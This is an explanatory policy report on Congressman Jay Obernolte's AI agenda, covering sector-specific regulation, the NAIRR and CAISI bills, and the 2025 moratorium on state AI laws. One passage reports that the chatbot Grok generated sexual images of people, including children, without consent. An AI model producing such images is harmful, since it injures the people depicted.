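# Jay Obernolte's AI agenda as chairman of the House Research and Technology Subcommittee

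## Obernolte, his subcommittee and the 2024 AI Task Force report

Jay Obernolte is a Republican congressman from California who has led much of the US House of Representatives' work on artificial intelligence. He studied computer engineering at the California Institute of Technology and earned a master's degree in AI at the University of California, Los Angeles. He was working towards a doctorate there when his video game sideline became successful, according to WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), and he left academia for the business, FarSight Studios, which he still owns. After local office and six years in the California State Assembly, he entered the House in January 2021. In 2024 he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the AI Task Force, a bipartisan House group that spent the year deciding what Congress should do about AI. He has chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee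 of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee since February 2025. In April 2026 House Republicans elected him their policy chair, a leadership post responsible for developing the party's positions.

Obernolte's AI agenda has four main parts. The first is sector-specific regulation, in which the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine or aviation also handle AI in those fields, and Congress creates no separate AI regulator. The second is federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The third is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement methods and standards, most of them voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. The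 fourth is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers shared access to computing power, data and models they could not afford alone.

### What the subcommittee can and cannot do

A House subcommittee chairman chooses the subjects of hearings and most of the witnesses. He can press agencies for answers by letter. Like any member, he can introduce bills, but his are more likely than most to get a hearing. He cannot move a bill to the House floor by himself. That takes action by the full committee, chaired by Brian Babin of Texas, and then by the majority leadership, which controls the floor schedule.

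The subcommittee covers AI research and development, science education and federal science programmes, according to *Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee* (2025), from Obernolte's office. House rules also give the Science Committee charge of NIST and the National Science Foundation, the agency that runs NAIRR, so standards and shared computing fall within Obernolte's remit. Rules for AI companies mostly fall outside it, because the House assigns interstate commerce and consumer protection to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A bill that puts general duties on AI developers, or stops states from doing so, goes mainly to that committee, where Obernolte is one of more than fifty members.

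Even Energy and Commerce has only part of the subject, since copyright belongs to the Judiciary Committee and banking to Financial Services. Obernolte said that when he led the Task Force, he was surprised by how many committees shared the subject. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025) records him telling an audience in February 2025 that nearly every policy committee would have to act. He wanted the House to turn the Task Force into a select committee that could get the work started. The idea met resistance. He told Axios the same month that existing committees suspected an attempt to take their jurisdiction, but said he did not mind if the House sent the resulting bills to two or three of them at once.

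### What he thought before 2024

Obernolte's early work on AI was about research. In June 2021, in his first year in Congress, he introduced a bill for the National Science Foundation to fund fellowships and traineeships for graduate students in AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee announced the bill, which had Democratic and Republican sponsors.

Obernolte made his views on regulation public in spring 2023, after Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other technology figures signed a letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. He told Fox News that the letter was too vague to act on and argued that Congress should name the bad outcomes it wants to prevent before writing rules. He thought a pause was unrealistic because unscrupulous developers would continue their work and Congress had little authority to order one. He also opposed a European proposal to make AI developers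 apply for permits. He said that without a clear purpose, a permit system would only move the problem from legislators to officials, and he asked why a bureaucracy would handle such poorly defined risks any better.

Obernolte wanted a federal privacy law to be the first step in regulating AI. He argued for it in his May 2023 opinion piece, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, and again a month later in *The Role of Congress in Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Ripon Forum. The essay lists deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign manipulation of public opinion as risks. He criticised European privacy rules for focusing on mechanisms instead of outcomes, and described AI as "fundamentally still just software", able to do only what people tell it to do.

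The essay and the Fox News interview already contain much of his later position, including the focus on outcomes, the distrust of the European model and the view of AI as a tool. But neither proposes that existing agencies regulate AI, or raises the question of state laws. By November 2024, with the Task Force's report nearly finished, he was describing a "hub and spoke" system of sector regulators to WTOP as the group's recommendation. He may have leaned that way earlier, but the public record suggests that he already held his principles when he joined the Task Force and adopted the plan for sector regulators during its work.

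### What the Task Force recommended

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the Task Force in February 2024. According to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries's office, each appointed twelve members from the committees that deal with AI. The Democrats included Bill Foster, Don Beyer and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and the Republicans included Darrell Issa, French Hill and Kat Cammack. The group met 25 times and delivered its report on 17 December 2024.

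The report is 273 pages long, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) counts 15 chapters, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. The report is not binding, and a task force cannot send bills to the floor. Obernolte told the Ripon Society audience that the members wrote it as a "checklist" for later Congresses, beginning with the one that opened in January 2025.

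Seven principles frame the recommendations. Legislators should check whether an AI problem is new before they write a law for it. They should promote innovation, protect people from harm, and help the government use AI well. They should also rely on sector regulators, proceed incrementally, and keep people at the centre of policy. Almost any member of Congress could endorse most of these principles. Only the sectoral and incremental principles have real consequences for legislation, and Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) highlighted the same two.

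The Task Force recommended that Congress keep the existing division of labour among sector regulators and equip each agency to deal with AI in its own field. It favoured an incremental approach because the technology was changing quickly. At the report's launch, Obernolte said it would be foolish to think Congress knew enough to pass "one big bill" and be finished. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, quoted the remark with approval.

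The Task Force devoted a chapter to preemption. Its members described preemption as a tool Congress could use but warned that it raises complex legal and policy questions. They explained that its main forms are a federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, and a ceiling, which does not. They recommended studying the federal and state laws that already affect AI across sectors, but did not recommend that Congress override state AI laws or specify which ones to override.

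Some supporters of preemption were disappointed. In a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Thierer and Patja (2024), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained mainly that the Task Force had not dealt adequately with the growing patchwork of state rules. The group's need for consensus helps explain the gap. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) calls the report a consensus product, and the twelve Democrats and twelve Republicans could agree to study the question but could not yet settle it. Still, Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the Task Force, told the Ripon Society audience that he too preferred a federal framework to fifty different ones.

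In February 2025, within weeks of the report, Obernolte went further than it had. He said that debating floors and ceilings was the wrong approach, since broad minimum or maximum standards could themselves produce a patchwork. He wanted Congress to decide "issue by issue" who is responsible, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors 'issue by issue' approach to AI regulation* (2025). He gave the example of insurance rates, which states have long regulated. Somebody has to decide whether an insurer's use of AI to set those rates is a state or federal matter. This is a modest form of preemption, and it fits the Task Force's caution fairly well. Three months later House Republicans proposed the moratorium, a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, which is much harder to reconcile with that caution.

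On standards, the Task Force backed the existing American practice, in which industry-led bodies write voluntary standards and NIST contributes technical work. Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Obernolte urged Congress to enact the Task Force's recommendations, ideally with a central repository of methods for testing and evaluating AI models. He later sought to create that repository by writing CAISI into law.

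Two members have described the report as a call to codify NAIRR, that is, to give the programme a permanent basis in statute. Beyer did so in a statement carried by the Augusta Free Press, and he named the CREATE AI Act as the bill that would codify it. Obernolte gave the same account of the report in August 2025 to Barbara Humpton, the president of Siemens USA, in Humpton's *A balanced vision for regulating AI*. He argued that if only the largest companies can afford the computing power and data needed to build the most advanced models, research loses the openness and peer review that universities bring to it. He had named the same concern among his priorities before the new Congress met, in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*.

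### The case for sector-specific regulation

Obernolte wants government to regulate the outcomes of AI use rather than the tool itself. He usually explains this position by comparing a pacemaker and a video game that use the same AI model. A mistake by the model may kill a patient with the pacemaker but would only annoy someone playing the game. "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles," he said at a Washington conference in February 2026, as MeriTalk reported. A single rule for the model would be either too strict for the game or too loose for the pacemaker. He finds support in NIST's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI, which treats risk as highly dependent on context.

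Obernolte thinks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should judge the pacemaker. The agency has regulated medical devices for decades, and by late 2024 it had processed more than a thousand applications involving AI. Obernolte cites that figure to counter the common belief that AI in the United States is unregulated. He told Humpton that the FDA may not know everything it needs to know about AI, but that teaching it would be far easier than teaching a new AI agency everything the FDA has learned about keeping patients safe. He makes the same argument about the highway safety agency and self-driving cars, and about the Federal Aviation Administration and aircraft electronics. According to a summary of his remarks by the law firm Fisher Phillips, he has also applied it to workplace safety and discrimination.

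A new agency would also add a second layer of approval. Obernolte says Europe has made this mistake and that companies there will need a further licence from an AI regulator for anything beyond the lowest-risk uses. He overstates the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which adds duties for high-risk systems but lets many developers assess their own compliance. Makers of medical devices generally go through the same certifying bodies that already check their products. His concern about cost does not depend on the overstatement. He told WTOP that Apple and Google have lawyers for this kind of thing, while two people starting a company in a garage do not.

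In 2023 Obernolte asked why a bureaucracy would do any better than Congress, yet sector-specific regulation relies on bureaucracies such as the FDA. The most likely explanation is that he was objecting to officials with no defined harm to prevent, whereas the FDA has defined harms to prevent, such as pacemaker failures. On that reading, sector-specific regulation answers his 2023 question, because Congress settled long ago which outcomes the FDA, the aviation regulator and the others exist to prevent.

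Obernolte admits that the agencies lack expertise in AI. "We can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI," he said in April 2025, in the speech that Nextgov covered. He wants them to share common methods for testing models, regulatory sandboxes where they can try out risky systems under controlled conditions, and a pool of technical staff that any agency can call on. CAISI, which is part of NIST, would develop the tools, and the FDA or the aviation regulator would use them under its own legal powers. By 2026 he was presenting preemption as the other half of the plan. Congress would decide which questions belong to interstate commerce and leave the rest to the states.

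Medicine is his best example, though an imperfect one. Bera, who is a doctor, pointed out at the Ripon Society event that an algorithm can change after a regulator approves it, so the product may be quite different a year later. An algorithm tested on patients in San Francisco might also work badly in a small rural hospital in Alabama. These problems don't call for a new AI agency, but they suggest that the FDA would need to do more than process applications, and that the toolbox would have to include ways to check systems after approval.

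### Who answers for a general-purpose model?

A pacemaker has a specific purpose and a regulator before it reaches a patient. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, trains it once and then offers it to hospitals, banks, game studios and anyone with a web browser, for many different uses. The FDA can examine a medical product that contains the model, but no sector agency is responsible for examining the model itself.

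A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony openparliament.ca reproduces, argued that regulating a model one use at a time is a losing game of whac-a-mole, because people will use the same model in health care today, in space exploration tomorrow and in software engineering the day after. The witness accepted that many risks need rules at the level of the application, and was arguing about the extreme ones, where the danger comes from the model's capability itself. This is the main point of disagreement with Obernolte. The risk from software in a pacemaker comes from where it is used, but if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger is much the same whichever product gives the novice access to it.

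Some risks arise before there is a product. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation of the most advanced AI should often focus on what a developer does, and less narrowly on the properties of its models. Examples include how a company guards its secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems, neither of which a regulator of medical devices or aircraft would have reason to ask about.

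Comments by LawAI, a legal research institute, on a draft California report about frontier models, the most capable ones, also offer an answer to Obernolte's concern for small firms. The institute argued that it is reasonable to worry about stifling innovation where many start-ups are trying to bring AI into a field such as health care, but less so in frontier development, where the developers are a few large, well-funded companies. It wanted at least some policies to treat foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run, as a separate category. Obernolte's own account of the market supports this distinction, because if only the biggest companies can afford to train these models, a rule for their developers need not burden a two-person start-up.

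Obernolte has come close to conceding the problem. When Humpton asked about manufacturing, he described a robot arm working behind caution tape, where few failures are possible and quality control catches most of them. He said a consumer chatbot's use is so open-ended that regulators have to worry about it helping someone build a biological weapon, encouraging a teenager towards suicide or showing racial bias. He did not say which regulator would be responsible. The nearest candidate is the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy, but it usually acts after the harm and has no system for reviewing models in advance.

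Obernolte's reply to the objection, as far as he had one by early 2026, was CAISI, a central body that would study the models themselves and whose findings every sector regulator could use. This would solve part of the problem, since the FDA and the aviation agency would not each have to work out how to test the same model. But it would not help where no agency has authority, and better tests do not oblige developers to run them or to hold back a model that fails. CAISI's own position was also weak, because as of June 2026 it rested on a decision by the Commerce Secretary rather than a statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The following month Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026),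 from Obernolte's office, explains that the act would place federal duties directly on the developers of the most advanced models.

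## The subcommittee's work on NIST standards and shared research computing

In February 2025, soon after he became subcommittee chairman, Obernolte told a technology policy conference in Washington that he wanted to make NAIRR permanent. He was also still pressing for a select committee on AI, which other committees were resisting. According to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*, he would also accept a working group or a new task force, as long as some group of members concentrated on the subject.

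The House did not create a select committee or any other successor to the Task Force, and Obernolte's bills went to the existing committees. A select committee might have kept more members working on AI, but it probably would not have brought his bills closer to a floor vote. Most House select committees cannot send bills to the floor, and he was content for the standing committees to keep that power.

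### NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, and planned to run it for two years. Axios (2024) reported that it offers researchers computing power, data, software and training. Most users are academics and students, who apply with a research project and, if accepted, get time on a federal supercomputer or a company's cloud service. Federal agencies pay for part of this, and technology companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate much of the rest. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left the pilot's future uncertain.

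Some of Obernolte's colleagues were worried about the cost of a permanent programme. He told FedScoop that companies would donate "the vast majority of the compute and the data" and that the government would only need to provide a framework for managing it. This may have reassured Republicans who wanted to cut spending, but it is in tension with his main argument for NAIRR, that advanced research should not take place only inside the largest companies. If NAIRR runs on donations, those companies still own many of the machines and can reduce their gifts. Academics could publish what they learned on donated computers, which would protect the openness he cares about, but the amount of research they could do would depend on how much companies gave. The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated in January 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, far more than companies gave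 to the pilot.

The CREATE AI Act would turn the pilot into a permanent programme at the NSF. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since left Congress, introduced it in 2023. In her version, a steering group of federal agencies would set NAIRR's direction and an outside organisation would run it day to day. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofit institutions could use it, along with federal agencies and some small businesses that receive federal research money.

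Committees in both the House and the Senate approved the bill in 2024, but it did not become law. Obernolte reintroduced it in March 2025, and Babin's full committee did not vote on it until fifteen months later.

### CAISI and the January 2026 hearing

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 to lead federal work on AI safety and to evaluate advanced models. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. CAISI continued to evaluate models. That autumn it published a report that compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones and considered the models' possible implications for national security. Obernolte praised the report.

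On 14 January 2026 the subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published the previous July. In opening remarks published by the House Science Committee, Obernolte said that the plan and the Task Force's report both supported NAIRR, AI education in schools and better evaluation of models. He announced that a forthcoming bill, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law.

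He argued that doing so would provide continuity. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing records him saying that the Biden and Trump versions had many of the same functions, and that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand new agency" for a long-term mission. He also repeated his idea of CAISI as a shared toolbox for sector regulators.

MeriTalk reported that Kratsios agreed with Obernolte that a law was needed, but the transcript is less clear. In his answer, Kratsios called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda", welcomed its change from a safety institute and said it should concentrate on standards, but he did not say whether Congress should pass a law.

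Kratsios also said that AI evaluation had placed an "unfortunate overemphasis" on a handful of frontier models. He was answering Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, who had asked about the READ AI Models Act, a bill she and Obernolte had written to create standard, voluntary documentation for AI models. She compared the documentation to nutrition labels. Kratsios expected most businesses to use smaller models adapted to specific jobs in fields such as finance, health and agriculture, and he wanted NIST to develop the science of measuring those. This approach is close to Obernolte's toolbox, since the FDA is more likely to encounter an AI model inside a medical product than on its own. It does less to address the concern that a general-purpose model might help someone build a weapon.

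The two men agreed on sector-specific regulation. Kratsios said that the FDA should continue to regulate medical diagnostics that use AI, and that the Federal Aviation Administration should continue to regulate drones. He called the EU's AI Act a mistake. Obernolte also asked where a federal law should limit state AI laws. Kratsios named three areas that President Trump's December 2025 executive order would leave to the states: child safety, infrastructure for AI computing and data, and state governments' purchase and use of AI.

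Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the full committee, thought that order unconstitutional. It directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. Lofgren said some California bills had gone too far, but she objected to stopping states from protecting people while Congress passed nothing itself. She also asked why federal agencies could still use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had generated sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. Kratsios said he had no part in procurement decisions and that agencies should remove employees who misused such tools, but he did not answer her question about paying the company.

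The criticism of cuts at NIST mattered more for Obernolte's own plans. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said the 2026 budget cut $325 million from NIST and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programme. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said NIST had fired more than 400 people and the NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios replied that he did not know the details of the NIST firings, but that agencies should have the right team for their goals. He told Babin that the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI research steady while trying to reduce other spending.

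Obernolte had expected the administration's cuts to do less damage. In February 2025 he told Axios that he was "a deep believer" in government funding for basic science, but that most of the cuts would turn out to have removed waste. His plan for sector regulators relies on NIST's tests, so cuts to NIST could weaken it. Protecting the AI budget only partly solves this problem, because CAISI also draws on NIST's wider expertise in measurement and security.

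### The American Leadership in AI Act

On 27 April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 proposals, many from bills other members had already introduced. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the package as a way to carry out many of the Task Force's recommendations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) follows the Task Force most closely on research and standards. The Task Force wanted Congress to codify NAIRR and strengthen the science of AI evaluation, and the bill would establish both NAIRR and CAISI in law. It also includes prize competitions for AI research, a research programme at the Department of Energy and support for American participation in international standards bodies. The Task Force recommended investing in AI teaching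 in schools, and the bill would fund AI literacy for pupils and teachers as well as university scholarships.

Other parts of the act correspond to the Task Force's broad principles. To improve the government's use of AI, the act provides for AI officers in federal agencies and a council to coordinate them. To protect people from harm, it would give victims of fake intimate images more legal remedies and increase the penalties for fraud that uses AI. It would also protect whistleblowers who report AI risks. LegisLetter's *Jay Obernolte* lists a separate bill on that subject among Obernolte's own.

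The package has no section on preemption, data privacy, or safety duties for the developers of the most advanced models. The Task Force had given preemption a chapter, and Obernolte in 2023 had called data privacy the first step in regulating AI. Lieu and Obernolte had collected the proposals that Republicans and Democrats could already agree on. This is consistent with the Task Force's advice to proceed incrementally, but it left the hardest questions for other bills.

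The House referred the act to seven committees, including Agriculture, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. A bill that involves so many committees is hard to move quickly. The Science Committee soon took up several of the act's main subjects as separate bills.

### The bill to write CAISI into law

On 18 June 2026 Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, with Babin and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, among its sponsors. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In the April package, CAISI's purposes were to advance the measurement of AI reliability, security and safety and to help develop voluntary standards. The June bill gives more weight to national and economic security, and the new name reflects that change.

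The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the revised text that the committee took up a week later, lists the centre's duties. It would:

- evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
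- study defences against threats such as tampering, theft of a model's capabilities and "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- help NIST's laboratories develop standards, then check whether companies adopt them and what stops those that don't.

The centre would have 180 days to define which systems are important enough to national or economic security for most of this work.

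All of this would be voluntary for companies, because the bill gives the centre no power to make or enforce rules. This fits Obernolte's sectoral plan, under which the FDA or another regulator decides whether a particular use requires a test. A voluntary approach is also practical, because companies are more likely to let government scientists examine an unreleased model if those scientists cannot punish them for what they find.

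The bill's confidentiality rules apply that reasoning broadly. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer told the centre about a dangerous weakness in its model, the FDA apparently could not use that disclosure to regulate the developer. The agency could still use the centre's testing methods, and the director could choose to publish evaluations. But this toolbox is weaker than the one Obernolte described to Kratsios, because it would keep some of the most useful evidence from regulators.

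The committee mainly debated money when it considered the bill on 25 June. Congress had provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). (A broader draft bill would also have the centre certify outside auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported.) Babin supported an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte withdrew his amendment and said that nobody could yet know how much the centre would need. The $100 million would have been a ceiling, since Congress decides each year how much of an authorised sum to provide.

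The bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal civil service rules, with pay as high as the vice president's, to help the centre compete with AI companies for a few people. The secretary could appoint other staff, but on ordinary government terms. Fifteen specialists is a small number for a centre that must test American and foreign models, follow new security threats and support standards for the whole economy. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit, then withdrew that amendment too, because he was unsure of the right number.

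The bill would protect the centre's survival more than its independence. The Commerce Secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term, so a new administration could still change the centre's leadership and priorities. Obernolte would presumably answer that duties set in law are harder to ignore than a mission that a secretary can rewrite. The director would also have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The law would expire after five years, which is curious for a bill meant to provide continuity, although five guaranteed years would still carry the centre through the next change of president.

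### The June 2026 votes and the House floor

The committee approved the CAISI bill and the CREATE AI Act, each by 29 votes to 0. Before the CAISI vote, according to the House Science Committee, members accepted Democratic amendments that added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments. The committee also amended the CREATE AI Act so that NAIRR's resources would work together.

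This was limited progress for NAIRR. The same committee had approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024, as one of nine AI bills, so the bill took 21 months to return to the same stage. Meanwhile, the pilot had run past its planned two years. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) said the bill had been "ready for the finish line" in the last Congress and hoped it would finally take the programme beyond the pilot phase.

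The committee advanced eight other AI bills on the same day. Five concerned NIST's work:

- guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI models;
- the documentation bill by McBride and Obernolte;
- standards for identifying the origin of digital content;
- a voluntary system for reporting flaws in AI;
- better measurement of data centres' energy and water use.

The other three covered AI education at the NSF, AI literacy in schools and training for people who build and evaluate trustworthy AI. Only two of the day's ten bills drew opposition, with one Republican voting against each.

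The committee was less united than its near-unanimous votes suggested, because those votes depended partly on keeping disputed subjects out of the bills. Members rejected amendments to put an NSF programme called EXPANDAI into law and to create up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. Both ideas had been in the package that Obernolte and Lieu introduced two months earlier. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the data centre bill if she proposed an amendment about the effects on nearby communities. Babin replied that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

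None of the ten had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that the House had voted on none of the 11 AI bills its committees had approved over the summer. The next day, McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) reported that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November elections. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

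Neither of Obernolte's two bills appeared to have had a floor vote by early December. Either will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. The bills could also become law as part of the annual defence bill. The National AI Initiative Act, which Obernolte's CAISI bill would amend, became law that way in January 2021.

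## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and Obernolte's case for preemption

In February 2025 Obernolte urged Congress to show the states that it could act on AI, telling a Washington technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing" (Route Fifty, *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws*, 2025). Three months later he defended a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that included no federal rules to replace them.

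Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the proposal on 11 May as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Guthrie said Obernolte had been instrumental in drafting it, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, that the proposal surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

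### What the moratorium would have stopped

The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any existing or new law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Temporary Pause of State AI Laws Clears Procedural Hurdle* (2025) quotes the third category's broad definition, which covers any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. The ban could therefore have covered state rules on software that ranks job applicants as well as rules on chatbots.

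The moratorium exempted state laws that made it easier to deploy AI, and it allowed states to apply general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI as they would to anything else. Before the floor vote, House Republicans added wording about interstate commerce and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes would help preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

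Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes. But senators can strike provisions that have no real bearing on the budget. The moratorium accompanied $500 million for AI in federal computer systems, and Obernolte argued that it made no sense to spend that money while conflicting state laws interfered with the results. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told Privacy Daily that the moratorium was "a substantive policy, not a financial one".

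The committee approved the text on 14 May after rejecting an amendment to remove the moratorium, and Luz Rivas failed to remove it in the Rules Committee. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, since taxes and spending dominated the debate. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would vote no if it came back from the Senate.

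### Obernolte's defence

Obernolte's argument began with the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce between the states. He told the February conference that AI was "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". Few of his opponents disputed this. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, agreed that Energy and Commerce existed to write laws for the whole nation, but said that states had to step in when Congress took forever to pass anything. Although the Constitution lets Congress displace state AI laws, that doesn't show that Congress should do so before it has written its own.

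Obernolte made the rest of his case on 21 May, at an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI regulation. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he said the moratorium was urgent because state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of the year. But most bills never become law. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force that summer, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes.

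He then answered the charge that the moratorium was a gift to large technology companies by repeating that these companies can cope with many different laws, while "two innovators in a garage" cannot. Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small firms, but a state can exempt those firms from its rules, and the moratorium would have given the largest developers the same relief as small ones. Kak added that many small businesses buy AI rather than build it, and that they too need protection from sellers who make false claims.

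Obernolte argued for acting before Congress had its own AI law by pointing to its long failure to pass a federal privacy act. He said states had written privacy laws first, grown attached to them and become the main opponents of a federal standard, and he wanted to prevent the same thing from happening with AI. Lori Trahan, who would write two bills with him a year later, blamed Republican leaders, who she said had killed the committee's last privacy bill when technology companies lobbied against it. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican presiding, replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one. The failure of that earlier bill supports Obernolte's argument, because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, had objected in 2022 that it offered less protection than California's law. State laws and industry lobbying both seem to have been obstacles, and a moratorium would have dealt only with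 the first.

By his own account, Obernolte did not want the ban to last ten years, and the long period was a way to put pressure on Congress. "I would love to see this be months, not years," he told the hearing, describing the length as a message that everyone needed to come to the table. He had told the committee much the same at its vote a week earlier, according to *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025).

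This is the least convincing part of his case. If Congress had done nothing, the moratorium would have continued, and companies that preferred no regulation would have had no reason to negotiate. Trahan agreed with him that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she thought the moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay. State laws probably put more pressure on the industry to accept a federal law than a ten-year moratorium would have.

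In February 2026 Obernolte called the moratorium "a messaging amendment". In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he says that its supporters never expected it to get out of committee and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. This is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2025. The committee's chairman had put the moratorium in the committee's own text, Republicans had the votes to approve it, and Obernolte had argued that it belonged in the budget. His claim that he never wanted the moratorium to last a full ten years is more credible, because he had made it from the start.

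### The objection that it left a gap

On 16 May a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the moratorium. Castor listed state laws they wanted to protect, including those on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes meant to mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, and spam calls and texts. More than 260 state legislators also objected and called the proposal "reckless", according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The states argued that they had acted because Congress had not, and that blocking their laws without passing a federal one would leave nobody dealing with these harms.

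Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington state, thought Republicans should pass national protections before turning to preemption. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, accepted that most new AI law should be federal but wanted Congress to fill specific gaps and leave the states free to legislate elsewhere.

Outside the House committee, the dispute crossed party lines. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed the moratorium. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported it a year after signing one of the broadest state AI laws, although his spokesman said he would prefer a moratorium of two to four years.

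Obernolte told Privacy Daily that the attorneys general's argument about consumer protection was "spurious", because states could still enforce their laws on deceptive business practices as long as those laws did not single out AI. At the hearing he told critics to read the bill. Adam Thierer, who had proposed a "learning period" moratorium in 2024, made a similar case and said that civil rights law would also still apply.

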